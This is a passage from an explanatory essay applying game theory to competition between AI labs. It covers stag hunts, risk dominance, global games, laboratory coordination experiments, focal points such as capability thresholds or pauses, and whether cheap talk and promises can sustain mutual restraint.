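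| Above about 0.545 | Below 50% | Both | Restraint, by either criterion |

More danger never removes the racing equilibrium, but it reduces how confident a lab needs to be that its rival will restrain before it should restrain too. When the danger is 0.8, a lab should restrain even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

The middle zone moves down but does not disappear if the labs regard a disaster as worse than getting nothing. It runs from about 17% to 29% if they value a disaster at minus 100, and from about 3% to 5% if they value it at minus 1,000.

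### When each lab estimates the danger for itself

Harsanyi and Selten's observer starts from an assumption about beliefs that one could reject. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive risk dominance differently. In a *global game*, the players are unsure which of several games they are playing, and each receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about which one it is.

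Suppose the labs do not know *d* and consider every value equally likely before they look at any evidence. Each lab then makes its own estimate, which can be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, and the errors are independent. Suppose also that a government will shut down any lab that races if *d* is above 0.9, so restraint is dominant in that range.

1. A lab whose estimate is well below 0.375 races, because racing is dominant there.
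2. A lab with an estimate of exactly 0.375 thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is lower, in which case the rival will race. At 0.375 restraint would require complete confidence in the rival, so this lab races too.
3. Both labs can work this out, so each expects the other to race at 0.375 and slightly above. If the errors are spread evenly, this round of reasoning extends the racing zone to about 0.39, and the next extends it to about 0.40.
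4. At each new boundary, a lab can at best hope that its rival restrains whenever the rival's estimate is above the boundary, which has a probability of one half. The racing zone therefore keeps growing until the belief threshold falls to one half, at about 0.545.
5. The same reasoning works downwards from 0.9. A lab with an estimate just below 0.9 thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will restrain, which is far more than the 7% it needs. The restraint zone grows downwards until it also reaches about 0.545.

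In the only remaining outcome, each lab makes the risk-dominant choice, racing if its estimate is below 0.545 and restraining if it is above. This boundary hardly moves, however small the errors in the estimates are.

If the true value is 0.5, both labs know that they are in a stag hunt and that mutual restraint would give them twice as much as mutual racing. They race anyway because these facts aren't common knowledge. A lab with an estimate of 0.50 can't rule out that its rival's estimate is 0.48. A rival at 0.48 can't rule out 0.46, and seven such steps lead to an estimate at which racing is dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson make the same argument about Rousseau's hunters, each of whom looks around the forest and estimates the number of hares.

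*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of this literature, describes the result for two-player, two-action games as remarkably general. The result allows for players with different payoffs, and in the limit it doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or on the players' prior beliefs. The survey also argues that players need not go through the whole chain of reasoning, because in a symmetric game a player who treats the rival as equally likely to take either action will make the same choice.

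### What the argument assumes

The argument needs some values of *d* at which racing is dominant and others at which restraint is, which is why the example had to include a government that steps in above 0.9. Without the government, restraint would not be dominant at any *d*, so the downward reasoning could not begin. The upward reasoning would still work, so the labs must race if their estimates are below 0.545, but above that they could either race or restrain. Independent accidents could replace the government, since they make restraint dominant when *d* is above 0.6. The labs would then switch from racing to restraint at about 0.43.

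The labs' errors must also concern something that matters to both of them. Suppose instead that *d* is known to be 0.5, but each lab has an independent 10% chance of having a private reason to race whatever its rival does, such as a demand from an investor. If labs without such a reason restrain, each of them can be 90% confident that its rival will restrain too, which is well above the 60% it needs. Mutual restraint therefore remains an equilibrium for such labs, and so does mutual racing. Van Damme and Carlsson construct a similar case, in which each hunter may happen to meet a hare, and conclude that the right kind of uncertainty to model depends on the context. Their main model is a better fit for uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, while this one is a better fit for pressures inside one company.

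Public information raises a more serious objection. If both labs read the same safety evaluation, and each knows the other has read it, the result is close to common knowledge. A lab whose own evidence is slightly more or less reassuring than the published result will expect its rival's estimate to be closer to that result. It no longer thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so the step that extends the racing zone can fail.

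Morris and Shin calculate how accurate private signals must be, relative to public ones, to guarantee a single equilibrium. In their example, two players decide whether to invest in a project of uncertain quality θ. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays nothing. With private signals alone, each player invests if their own signal is above 0.5. If the players also see a public signal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if the private signals have standard deviations below about 0.034. If the public signal's standard deviation falls tenfold, to 0.01, the limit for the private signals falls about a hundredfold, to about 0.00035.

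AI labs have private evidence about their own systems, but they also see each other's publications and releases. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), a set of lecture slides, Morris and Shin acknowledge that later work had restored multiple equilibria by letting players observe public information that the game generates, such as market prices. A rival's product launches might have the same effect for AI labs. Global games therefore give a reason to worry about the middle zone, where a little doubt can undo restraint that both labs want, but they don't establish that the labs must race there.

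### Selection by trial and error

Models in which players don't reason about each other give a similar result. *Learning, Mutation, and Long-run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study populations whose members usually choose a best response to what others have been doing but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt.

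If 100 companies repeatedly play the running example in random pairs, with *d* at 0.5, restraint breaks down more easily than racing does. When all of them restrain, about 40 have to race by mistake at the same time before racing becomes the best response for the others. When all of them race, about 60 have to restrain by mistake at the same time before restraint becomes the best response, which is much less likely.

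This describes two large labs poorly. When only two players take turns responding, one mistake is enough to move them from either equilibrium to the other, so the number of mistakes needed no longer favours racing. Even in the population of 100, if each company errs 1% of the time, the probability of 40 mistakes in a given round is about 1 in 10^52. Labs also plan ahead, and a disaster may leave them no chance to learn from it. The result also depends on how players adjust. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) shows that a population that imitates its most successful members can end up in the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

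### Pairs and large groups

Laboratory experiments have tested how people make this choice when they cannot communicate. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's pay rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with the player's own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7.

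In groups of 14 to 16 people, effort quickly fell to the lowest level, but most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest level. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination*, Weber subtracted 40 cents from each payoff and reports that experiments with either set of payoffs found similar differences between small and large groups.

The payoffs help explain the difference. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will choose 7. A player with one partner therefore needs to be at least 50% confident in that partner, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be at least about 95% confident in each of them.

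Most of the pairs reached the payoff-dominant outcome, in a game that is exactly on the borderline of risk dominance if only levels 7 and 1 are considered. This is encouraging for two labs, but the labs' threshold in the running example is higher, at 60%. The pairs also played repeatedly, so they could use early rounds to show their partners what they would do.

A third lab would make restraint harder. Suppose restraint benefits a lab only if every rival also shows restraint, and the lab needs to be 60% confident that they all will. With four independent rivals, it would need to be about 88% confident in each. The theories of selection also give different answers once there are more than two players. Van Damme and Carlsson consider three hunters who can catch a stag worth 1 only if all of them cooperate, while each can get a smaller certain payoff by hunting hares. In a global game, the hunters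 choose the stag if the certain payoff is below 1/3. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance puts the limit at about 0.38, and the product of losses puts it at 1/2.

Crawford (1991) argued in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that players' uncertainty about one another seemed to drive these results, which traditional equilibrium refinements did not explain. He interpreted the players as adapting to what they saw. In their critical survey *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) attributed the frequency of coordination failure to the features of each experiment. Many readers had taken the early experiments to mean that such failure was common.

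### Laboratory stag hunts

Experiments with two players and two actions are closer to the running example. Here *cooperating* means hunting the stag, which corresponds to restraint, and the *safe action* is hunting hares, which corresponds to racing.

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three games with the same belief threshold, 80%. In each game, 64 people played 75 rounds with randomly chosen partners. The games differed in their *optimization premium*, which is how much a player gains by choosing the better action. By the eighth round, only 31% cooperated in the game with the largest premium, compared with 55% in the one with the middle premium, which suggests that the threshold was not all that mattered.

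In both games, fewer than 80% had cooperated in the first round, so the safe action was on average the better choice. A larger premium gave people a stronger reason to discover this. But the games also differed in how risky the safe action was. The safe action's payoff varied only a ninth as much as the payoff from cooperating in the game with the largest premium, compared with four ninths in the middle game. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, varied the premium and the relative riskiness separately. Raising the premium alone had no effect, but making the safe action relatively safer sharply increased the number of people who chose it.

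Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments with a new experiment. In the main version of the new experiment, 70 Brown University students played 16 different stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Mutual cooperation always paid 90 points and mutual safe play always paid 60, but the payoffs when one player cooperated and the other played safe varied from game to game. The table below shows some of the results.

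| Belief threshold | Risk-dominant action | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Cooperating | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | Cooperating | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | Cooperating | 59% | 40% |
| 55% | Safe action | 56% | 36% |
| 62% | Safe action | 47% | 20% |
| 80% | Safe action | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | Safe action | 40% | 9% |

The game with a threshold of 62% is closest to the running example. Nearly half its players cooperated at first, but only a fifth did by the end.

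Payoff dominance is a poor guide to these results. Mutual cooperation was payoff-dominant in all 16 games, yet a majority cooperated in only seven of them by round 15. Risk dominance is a better guide but also fails. In the game with a threshold of 47%, cooperating was risk-dominant, but most people ended up choosing the safe action. In the game with a threshold of 80%, half the players were still cooperating, perhaps because they lost only 20 points by cooperating alone. Overall, people cooperated less when the threshold was higher, but cooperation did not change suddenly at 50%.

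Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Dal Bó and colleagues paid other students in lottery tickets, a method designed to make people indifferent to risk, the students made much the same choices. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes another coordination game, in which only half the players chose the action that both criteria recommended.

People also cooperated more when they played a single game instead of 16 at once. Dal Bó and colleagues had 134 further students play just one of two games from the table, with thresholds of 40% and 62%. Cooperation was substantially higher in both games, and it rose with experience in the one with the 62% threshold. An earlier experiment in the pooled data had a threshold of 69%, and 53% of its 90 players were still cooperating in round eight. Each lab in the running example faces one rival in one contest, which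 is more like the single-game version, so the fall to 20% in the table probably makes the prospects for restraint look too bleak.

Practice with related games may also help. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar stag hunts instead of repeating one, and play converged to the payoff-dominant equilibrium when a convention emerged. Labs also face a new but similar decision with each generation of AI systems. But players in an experiment can fail several times while a convention forms, and the labs may not be able to withstand that many failures.

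In *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Complete Information* (1995), Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance, which he had previously put first, and adopted risk dominance instead. This changes his answer for the running example from restraint to racing. The experiments give more support to his doubts about payoff dominance than to his choice of risk dominance.

Neither criterion can explain why groups playing the same game behaved so differently. In one of the 16 games, cooperating was risk-dominant with a threshold of 43%, but cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. In the earlier experiments, some sessions reached full cooperation even though the safe action was risk-dominant. Those sessions had the same payoffs as sessions where cooperation collapsed, so the difference must have come from the players and what they learned to expect of each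 other.

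## Focal points and shared expectations

Groups that played identical stag hunts ended up in different equilibria because their members came to expect different things of each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can often align their expectations without talking, by using clues outside the payoffs. A *focal point* is an outcome that players converge on because each expects the other to find it obvious.

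Schelling tested the idea informally on a few dozen people. He asked where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. When he asked people to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 out of 42 said heads. In another question, two people each claimed a share of $100, and both got nothing if the claims added up to more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

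People chose Grand Central as a meeting place because they thought others would, although it is no better for a meeting than a library or a bar. It would be less useful to two tourists who had never heard of it.

### What the payoff table leaves out

In the coin game, each player gets the prize if they match and nothing if they don't. Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a theory that uses only payoffs gives no reason to favour heads. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, say that traditional game theory excludes such labels "by fiat", which leaves it with criteria such as payoff dominance and risk dominance. Similarly, the table for the running example does not record whether the labs have raced for years or have only just started.

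Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people look for focal points or merely give the first answer that comes to mind. They let 88 people answer a set of questions however they liked, and paid 90 others for matching an unknown partner's answers to the same questions. When asked for a colour, the first group most often said blue (39%), but 59% of those trying to match said red. When asked for a number, the first group most often said 7 (11%), but 40% of those trying to match said 1. The people trying to match were looking for an answer that stood out, even if it wasn't the one people most often gave spontaneously.

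### Precedent

An outcome can also stand out because it happened last time. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. Each person expected others to follow the habit and so had a reason to follow it too, which confirmed everyone's expectations. Lewis called a self-sustaining regularity of this kind a convention, provided that another regularity could have served instead, such as having the person who received the call ring back.

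Lewis also required that each person want the others to conform. Mutual restraint in the running example could meet this condition, because a lab that restrains wants its rival to do the same. Mutual racing could not, because a racing lab would prefer its rival to stop, which would raise its payoff from 25 to 40. But precedent can sustain mutual racing as well as it can sustain mutual restraint, because each lab only has to expect the other to race.

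*Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford 2008) describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio that shows how much a first precedent can matter. In groups of seven, each person chose a number from 1 to 14, learned the group's median choice, and chose again. The payoffs rewarded staying fairly close to the median. Everyone choosing 3 was an equilibrium that paid each player 60, and everyone choosing 12 was one that paid each player 112.

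If the median was 7, a player's best response was 5, which pulled the group down towards 3. If the median was 8, the best response was 10, which pulled the group up towards 12. Crawford reports that groups locked in almost perfectly to the equilibrium on their side of this divide. A difference of one in the first median could therefore reduce each player's earnings in each later round by nearly half.

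### Two explanations of how people find focal points

According to *level-k reasoning*, people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player acts on instinct, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1. If level-0 players say heads slightly more often than tails, players at every higher level will say heads. Level 0 may exist only in what players imagine about each other.

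Costa-Gomes and Crawford tested this with 16 guessing games, each with 200 to 800 possible guesses. Crawford reports that 43 of the 88 players exactly matched a single theory's predictions in at least seven games. Of these, 20 fitted level 1, 12 fitted level 2, three fitted level 3 and eight fitted equilibrium. This is good evidence that many people reason in steps when a game is new to them, although these games had no shared labels for players to coordinate on.

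The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed another explanation, *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which rule would be best for the group if everyone followed it, and then follows it. Suppose two people win 10 each if both choose the first option, 10 each if both choose the second, 9 each if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. If nothing else distinguishes the first two options, the pair can only guess between them, so aiming for 10 yields 5 each on average. A team reasoner picks the third option because its payoff is unique, which lets both players settle on it and win 9.

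Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied games with this structure in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*. They found that people were more likely to reason about what was best for both players when that outcome also gave more equal payoffs than the alternatives. People were less likely to do so when both players would have earned more in another equilibrium, as in the example with 9 and 10. How people reason thus seems to depend partly on the game.

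The two explanations give different answers in the running example. If a level-1 lab thinks that a lab acting on instinct is equally likely to race or restrain, it makes the risk-dominant choice and races, as do labs at every higher level. Team reasoners would choose restraint, because both labs get 50 if they restrain and 25 if they race. Van Damme and Carlsson objected to treating players as if they reasoned as a group, but some people appear to reason that way. A lab that does so still gets only 10 if its rival reasons individually and races.

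Level-k reasoning can also lead to restraint. If a level-1 lab thinks an instinctive lab has a 70% chance of holding back, it expects a payoff of 38 from restraint and 35.5 from racing. It therefore holds back, and so do labs at higher levels. The outcome depends on what each lab thinks an ordinary AI lab would do by instinct.

### When the players prefer different outcomes

Focal points are less reliable when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Economists call such a game the *battle of the sexes*, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the ballet and the other a boxing match.

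Schelling had also tried his coin question with unequal prizes, where player A won more if both said heads and player B won more if both said tails. Most players still chose heads, including 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players. Two players paired at random would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with about 76% when the prizes were equal.

Crawford and colleagues found a sharper fall. They first asked people in Chicago to imagine choosing between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street, and winning a prize if they matched another player. When both players would get $100 at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get $101 and the other $100, with the extra dollar going to a different player at each building, only about 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower.

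They then ran a version for real money in which players chose X or Y. If both chose X, player 2 got the larger amount in the table below, and if both chose Y, player 1 did. If they chose differently, neither got anything.

| Payoffs for matching | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
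| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference made people match less often than if they had tossed coins. The players probably understood the aim, because the instructions in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix state that matching is in both players' interest.

Most players chose the option that favoured their partner when the payoffs differed by ten cents, but chose the option that favoured themselves when the difference was larger. Level-k reasoning can explain the switch. Suppose each player thinks their partner has a 52% chance of instinctively picking the option that pays the partner more. Choosing that option is then worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to the player, while choosing the option that pays the player more is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45. Both players therefore choose the option that favours their partner, and they fail to coordinate. If the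 larger prize is $6, the option that pays the player more is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so both players choose the option that favours themselves and again fail to coordinate.

If 70% of people are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the model predicts that 70% of player 1s and 30% of player 2s will choose X in the ten-cent game, close to the 78% and 28% in the table. But the fit requires the instinctive preference to lie between about 50.5% and 54.5%. The researchers worked out this range from the same results, so the explanation needs further tests.

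Higher stakes do not seem to help players coordinate when their prizes are unequal. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students each choose once between pieces of paper marked A and B. With equal prizes of £5, two random players would match 72% of the time, and with £15 this rose to 96%. When the prizes were £5 and £6, or £15 and £18, they would match only half the time. Tripling every prize shouldn't affect level-k players, so team reasoning more easily explains the improvement with equal prizes. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal prizes may make people think more as individuals or doubt that their partner will use the label.

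Experience may help people coordinate despite unequal payoffs, but it doesn't remove the conflict between fairness and efficiency. In *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (2018), players faced a series of repeated games in which the inequality gradually changed. They could be both fair and efficient when payoffs were equal, but had to trade one for the other when payoffs were unequal, and coordination became difficult.

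### A stopping rule for a leader and a follower

Two AI labs could face the same problem even if both had already decided to restrain themselves. Suppose one lab is ahead and each must adopt a rule for when to stop. Under rule A, each lab stops where it is today, so the leader keeps its lead and the labs split the prize 60 to 40. Under rule B, each lab stops at a set level of capability that neither has reached and that we assume is still safe. The leader gets there first and waits for the follower, and they split the prize equally.

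If the labs follow different rules, at least one will see the other advancing when it thinks the other should have stopped, and will take this for cheating. Both then race, and each has an expected payoff of 25, as in the running example.

| | Follower uses rule A | Follower uses rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader uses rule A | 60, 40 | 25, 25 |
| Leader uses rule B | 25, 25 | 50, 50 |

This game is a battle of the sexes. Both labs would rather share either rule than race, but the leader prefers rule A and the follower prefers rule B. The leader should use rule A if it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that the follower will. The follower should use rule A only if it thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance that the leader will.

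A bigger lead makes agreement harder. If rule A splits the prize 70 to 30, the leader will choose it if it is at least 36% confident that the other lab will choose it too, while the follower needs 83% confidence. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that the labs choose the same rule falls from 48% to 40%. If the leader's share under rule A is more than 75, the follower would rather race than accept it, and rule B is the only pure equilibrium.

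An appeal to fairness may not settle the matter, because the labs could disagree about whether fairness means treating them equally or making them equal. Rule B resembles the equal split of $100 in Schelling's question, and Faillo and colleagues' results suggest that equal payoffs help people think as a team. But the leader can say that rule A is equal too, because it makes both labs stop on the same day.

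The labs could find it easier to agree if they didn't know which of them was ahead. Both would favour rule A if each thought it was ahead, and rule B if each thought it was behind. A public ranking that clearly showed which lab was ahead would create the conflict in the table.

### Possible focal points for AI labs

For an outcome to work as a focal point for restraint, both labs would have to single it out, be able to see whether the other was keeping to it, and think it divided the burden evenly enough to accept. These conditions come from analysis, not experiment.

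A complete halt to AI development is easy to single out, but its terms are less clear than those of a ban on poison gas in war. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas a rule that allows some gas raises questions about how much, where and when. Labs would have to decide whether a halt covered safety research, small experiments and improvements to existing products. Rivals could see that new releases had stopped, but not whether internal training had. A halt would also freeze the leader's advantage, much as rule A would, and a follower that had borrowed heavily to catch up might be unable to afford it.

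The labs' published safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has a level called Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach it. Anyone can refer to such a level by name, which is an advantage over a threshold the labs would have to invent. But each lab writes its own framework, so one lab's Critical level need not be its rival's obvious stopping point. Each lab also does its own measuring, and a rival may learn that a lab has crossed the threshold only when that lab chooses to announce it. A shared threshold would work like rule B, since the leader would reach it first and bear the disadvantage of waiting.

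What OpenAI did next also matters, because precedent can give a threshold a meaning that its authors didn't intend. It announced the Critical designation on 1 September 2026 and, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Other labs could reasonably infer that "Critical" means "release with restrictions" and not "stop". A few more cases like this would make that reading hard to change. (Labs can also revise their frameworks, including any pledges to pause.)

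Round numbers make some lengths of delay stand out. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months, a more natural choice than 23 weeks. Both labs would still need to pick a starting date and check that work had really stopped. If they paused on the same day, a three-month lead would stay at about three months, but the burden would be uneven if one lab was about to launch a product and the other had just done so. A known end date also gives each lab a reason to prepare for a sprint when the delay is over.

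Two labs can match each other's last visible step without agreeing on a number. If one lab delays a release by a month, the other does the same. Each lab can observe these steps, and keeping them small limits what a lab loses if its rival doesn't follow. This approach is hard to start, because if the last visible step was a faster release, matching it means speeding up. Labs may also disagree about which step was the last one, or miss a change the rival made internally. By waiting a month, a leader might lose the first sale of a new capability, while a follower might lose only a month of catching up.

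Carrying on as before does best on all three counts. Both labs know what they did last year, each can tell fairly easily from releases whether the other is still doing it, and neither has to make a new sacrifice at the outset. In the running example, two labs that have been racing would still expect 25 each, although 50 each is available. A focal point can therefore keep players in the worse of two equilibria. Even the status quo is somewhat ambiguous in a fast-growing industry, since one lab might take it to mean spending the same amount as last year and the other, growing at the same rate.

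Of the four alternatives, a shared capability threshold seems most attractive to the trailing labs and least attractive to the leader, while the reverse is true of a complete halt. The experiments with unequal payoffs give little reason to think that labs would settle on either one without communicating.

### Talk of a race

Public talk about AI can also affect what labs expect of each other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the increasingly common narrative of an AI race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or increase the risk of conflict. They also explored ways of describing AI that might encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary on competition between countries, argued that the idea of an "AI arms race" misrepresented the risks and created new ones.

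One objection is that people talk about a race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, writing that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". They mention research groups competing for scarce talent and countries such as China announcing ambitions to lead the world in AI.

Whether the talk does harm depends on the game. If racing is dominant, as in the running example when *d* is 0.2, a lab will race no matter what it hears about its rival. Changing how people talk would then have no effect unless it also changed the payoffs.

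When *d* is 0.5, a lab races if its confidence in its rival's restraint is below 60%, so talk of a race could change the outcome. If such talk lowers a lab's confidence from 65% to 55%, the lab starts racing. Its rival, hearing the same talk and reasoning the same way, races too. The talk would then be accurate, even though neither lab would have raced without it.

Labs would be racing in either case, so evidence that they are racing can't settle the dispute. It would be more useful to know what each lab would do if it were sure its rival would hold back. The 2018 paper describes possible dangers but doesn't measure how much the narrative changes anyone's behaviour.

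Public claims about AI development may influence labs more than their accuracy justifies. When a newspaper calls AI development a race, each lab learns something about its rival and knows that its rival has read the same thing. A lab that privately doubts the story may still race because it expects its rival to believe it.

More hopeful language could work the same way, but only if labs believed it. Falsely telling labs that their rivals are cautious would put the most trusting lab at a disadvantage and make it less likely to believe the next reassurance.

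## Communication, promises and verification

Two labs that cannot settle on a stopping rule without communicating could talk to each other. Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. Such messages matter only if they change what a lab expects its rival to do.

### Which messages to believe

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes two tests for a player's message about what it will do. The message is *self-committing* if the player would want to keep its word once the listener believed it. The message is *self-signalling* if the player wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The table applies both tests to games from earlier sections.

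| Game | Message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | "We will restrain" | No. The lab races whatever its rival does | No. The rival races whether or not it believes the message |
| Stag hunt | "We will restrain" | Yes. If the rival restrains, restraint gives 50 and racing 40 | No. A lab that means to race also wants its rival to restrain, for 40 instead of 25 |
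| Chicken | "We will race" | Yes. If the rival restrains, racing gives 64 and restraint 50 | No. A lab that means to restrain also wants its rival to give way, for 50 instead of 16 |
| Choice of stopping rule | "We will use rule A", from the leader | Yes. If the follower uses rule A, the leader gets 60 by matching and 25 otherwise | Yes. A leader that means to use rule B wants the follower to use rule B |

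Talk should help most with the stopping rule, even though the labs disagree about which rule is better, because each would rather follow the other's rule than fail to match it. But they need to avoid speaking at the same time. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested a battle of the sexes game in 1989. Pairs matched 48% of the time without messages, 95% when one player could announce a choice, and only 55% when both announced at once, presumably because each often announced their own favourite.

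The stag hunt is harder, for a reason Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Suppose lab A promises restraint. If it means to keep the promise, it wants lab B to show restraint, because lab A then gets 50 instead of 10. If it means to race, it still wants lab B to show restraint, because lab A then gets 40 instead of 25. Lab A would make the same promise in either case, so lab B learns nothing from it.

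Even if lab A sincerely prefers mutual restraint, it might doubt that lab B will go along and decide to race to be safe. It would still gain if lab B believed its promise of restraint. More danger doesn't remove this gain. In the running example, a lone racer always takes a larger share of the prize than one of two racers does, at the same risk.

Farrell replied that Aumann's argument assumes lab A has already decided when it speaks. If lab A has yet to decide and expects lab B to believe its promise, its best choice is to keep it, since a payoff of 50 is better than 40. Lab B can work this out and so has a reason to believe the promise. But the reasoning is circular, because the promise is worth keeping only if lab B believes it. There is also an equilibrium in which both labs ignore each other's promises and race.

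A promise can also carry information if some labs dislike breaking their word or fear for their reputation. Suppose lab B thinks there is a 50% chance that lab A intends to show restraint, which is below lab B's belief threshold of 60%. If every sincere lab would promise restraint but only 60% of insincere labs would, hearing the promise raises lab B's confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, and lab B shows restraint. So a promise can be enough even if most insincere labs would make it, provided lab B was already close to its threshold.

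### Messages in experiments

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper and his colleagues tested messages in a stag hunt. The safe action paid 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise, so a player needed to be 80% confident that the other would choose it too. Without messages, almost no pairs reached the better equilibrium in the later rounds. When one player could send a message stating their intended action, 53% did, and when both could, 91% did.

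Two-way messages probably worked better because each player needed reassurance. A player who announces the risky action and hears nothing back still has to guess whether the other player believed it. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, a second message mostly created disagreement about which equilibrium to choose. It would help for one lab to propose a stopping rule and for both then to say they will follow it.

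Aumann's objection has less force in that stag hunt than in the running example, because a player who chose the safe action got 800 either way and had nothing to gain from misleading the other. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness tested a game in which a player who meant to play safe did want the other to take the risk. When players sent a message before choosing an action, they usually kept their word and reached the better equilibrium. When they chose first and then sent a message, coordination largely failed. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so the order made the difference. The results fit Farrell's reply when players spoke first and Aumann's argument when they chose first.

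*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, gives more support to Aumann. They found that messages were less informative, and less effective at producing the better equilibrium, when players had a reason to misrepresent their intentions.

A lab that promises restraint after ordering its chips and scheduling its next training run is like a player who has already chosen a move. Its rival should give more weight to a promise about a decision that both labs can see is still open. People in experiments may also feel bound by their word in a way that a company, whose managers and investors change, does not.

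### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

Even honest labs can have trouble reassuring each other if their messages sometimes get lost. Ariel Rubinstein described an extreme case in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which one can adapt to the running example.

Suppose *d* is equally likely to be 0.2, where racing is dominant, or 0.5, where the game is a stag hunt. Only lab A learns its value. If *d* is 0.5, lab A's computer automatically emails lab B's computer, which confirms receipt. Lab A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each lab then checks how many messages its computer has sent and received, and chooses an action.

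1. If lab A's computer sent nothing, *d* is 0.2 and lab A races.
2. If lab B received nothing, there is a 91% chance that *d* is 0.2, so lab B races.
3. If lab A sent a message and got no reply, either the message vanished or the reply did. The message is the likelier culprit, at 53%, because a reply can vanish only if the message arrived. Lab B races if it received nothing, so lab A can be at most 47% confident that lab B will restrain. It needs 60%, so it races.
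4. If lab B received one message and heard nothing after replying, it reasons about lab A in the same way, and it races too. The argument continues without end.

The labs never choose to restrain, however many confirmations they exchange. The exchange lasts ten messages on average, by which time both labs know that *d* is 0.5 and both know that the other knows it. They still lack common knowledge, because whichever lab sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived. Rubinstein considered the result paradoxical, since few people would expect players to behave this way after a long exchange.

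The result depends on restraint being the riskier choice. If the dangerous value of *d* were 0.6 instead of 0.5, lab A would need only 40% confidence at step 3, so its 47% would be enough and mutual restraint could be an equilibrium. The result also depends on the endless confirmations. If the system sent lab A's message once and nobody confirmed it, lab A would be 90% sure that it had arrived, and both labs could restrain whenever it arrived. Requiring one more confirmation before each act of restraint can therefore do harm.

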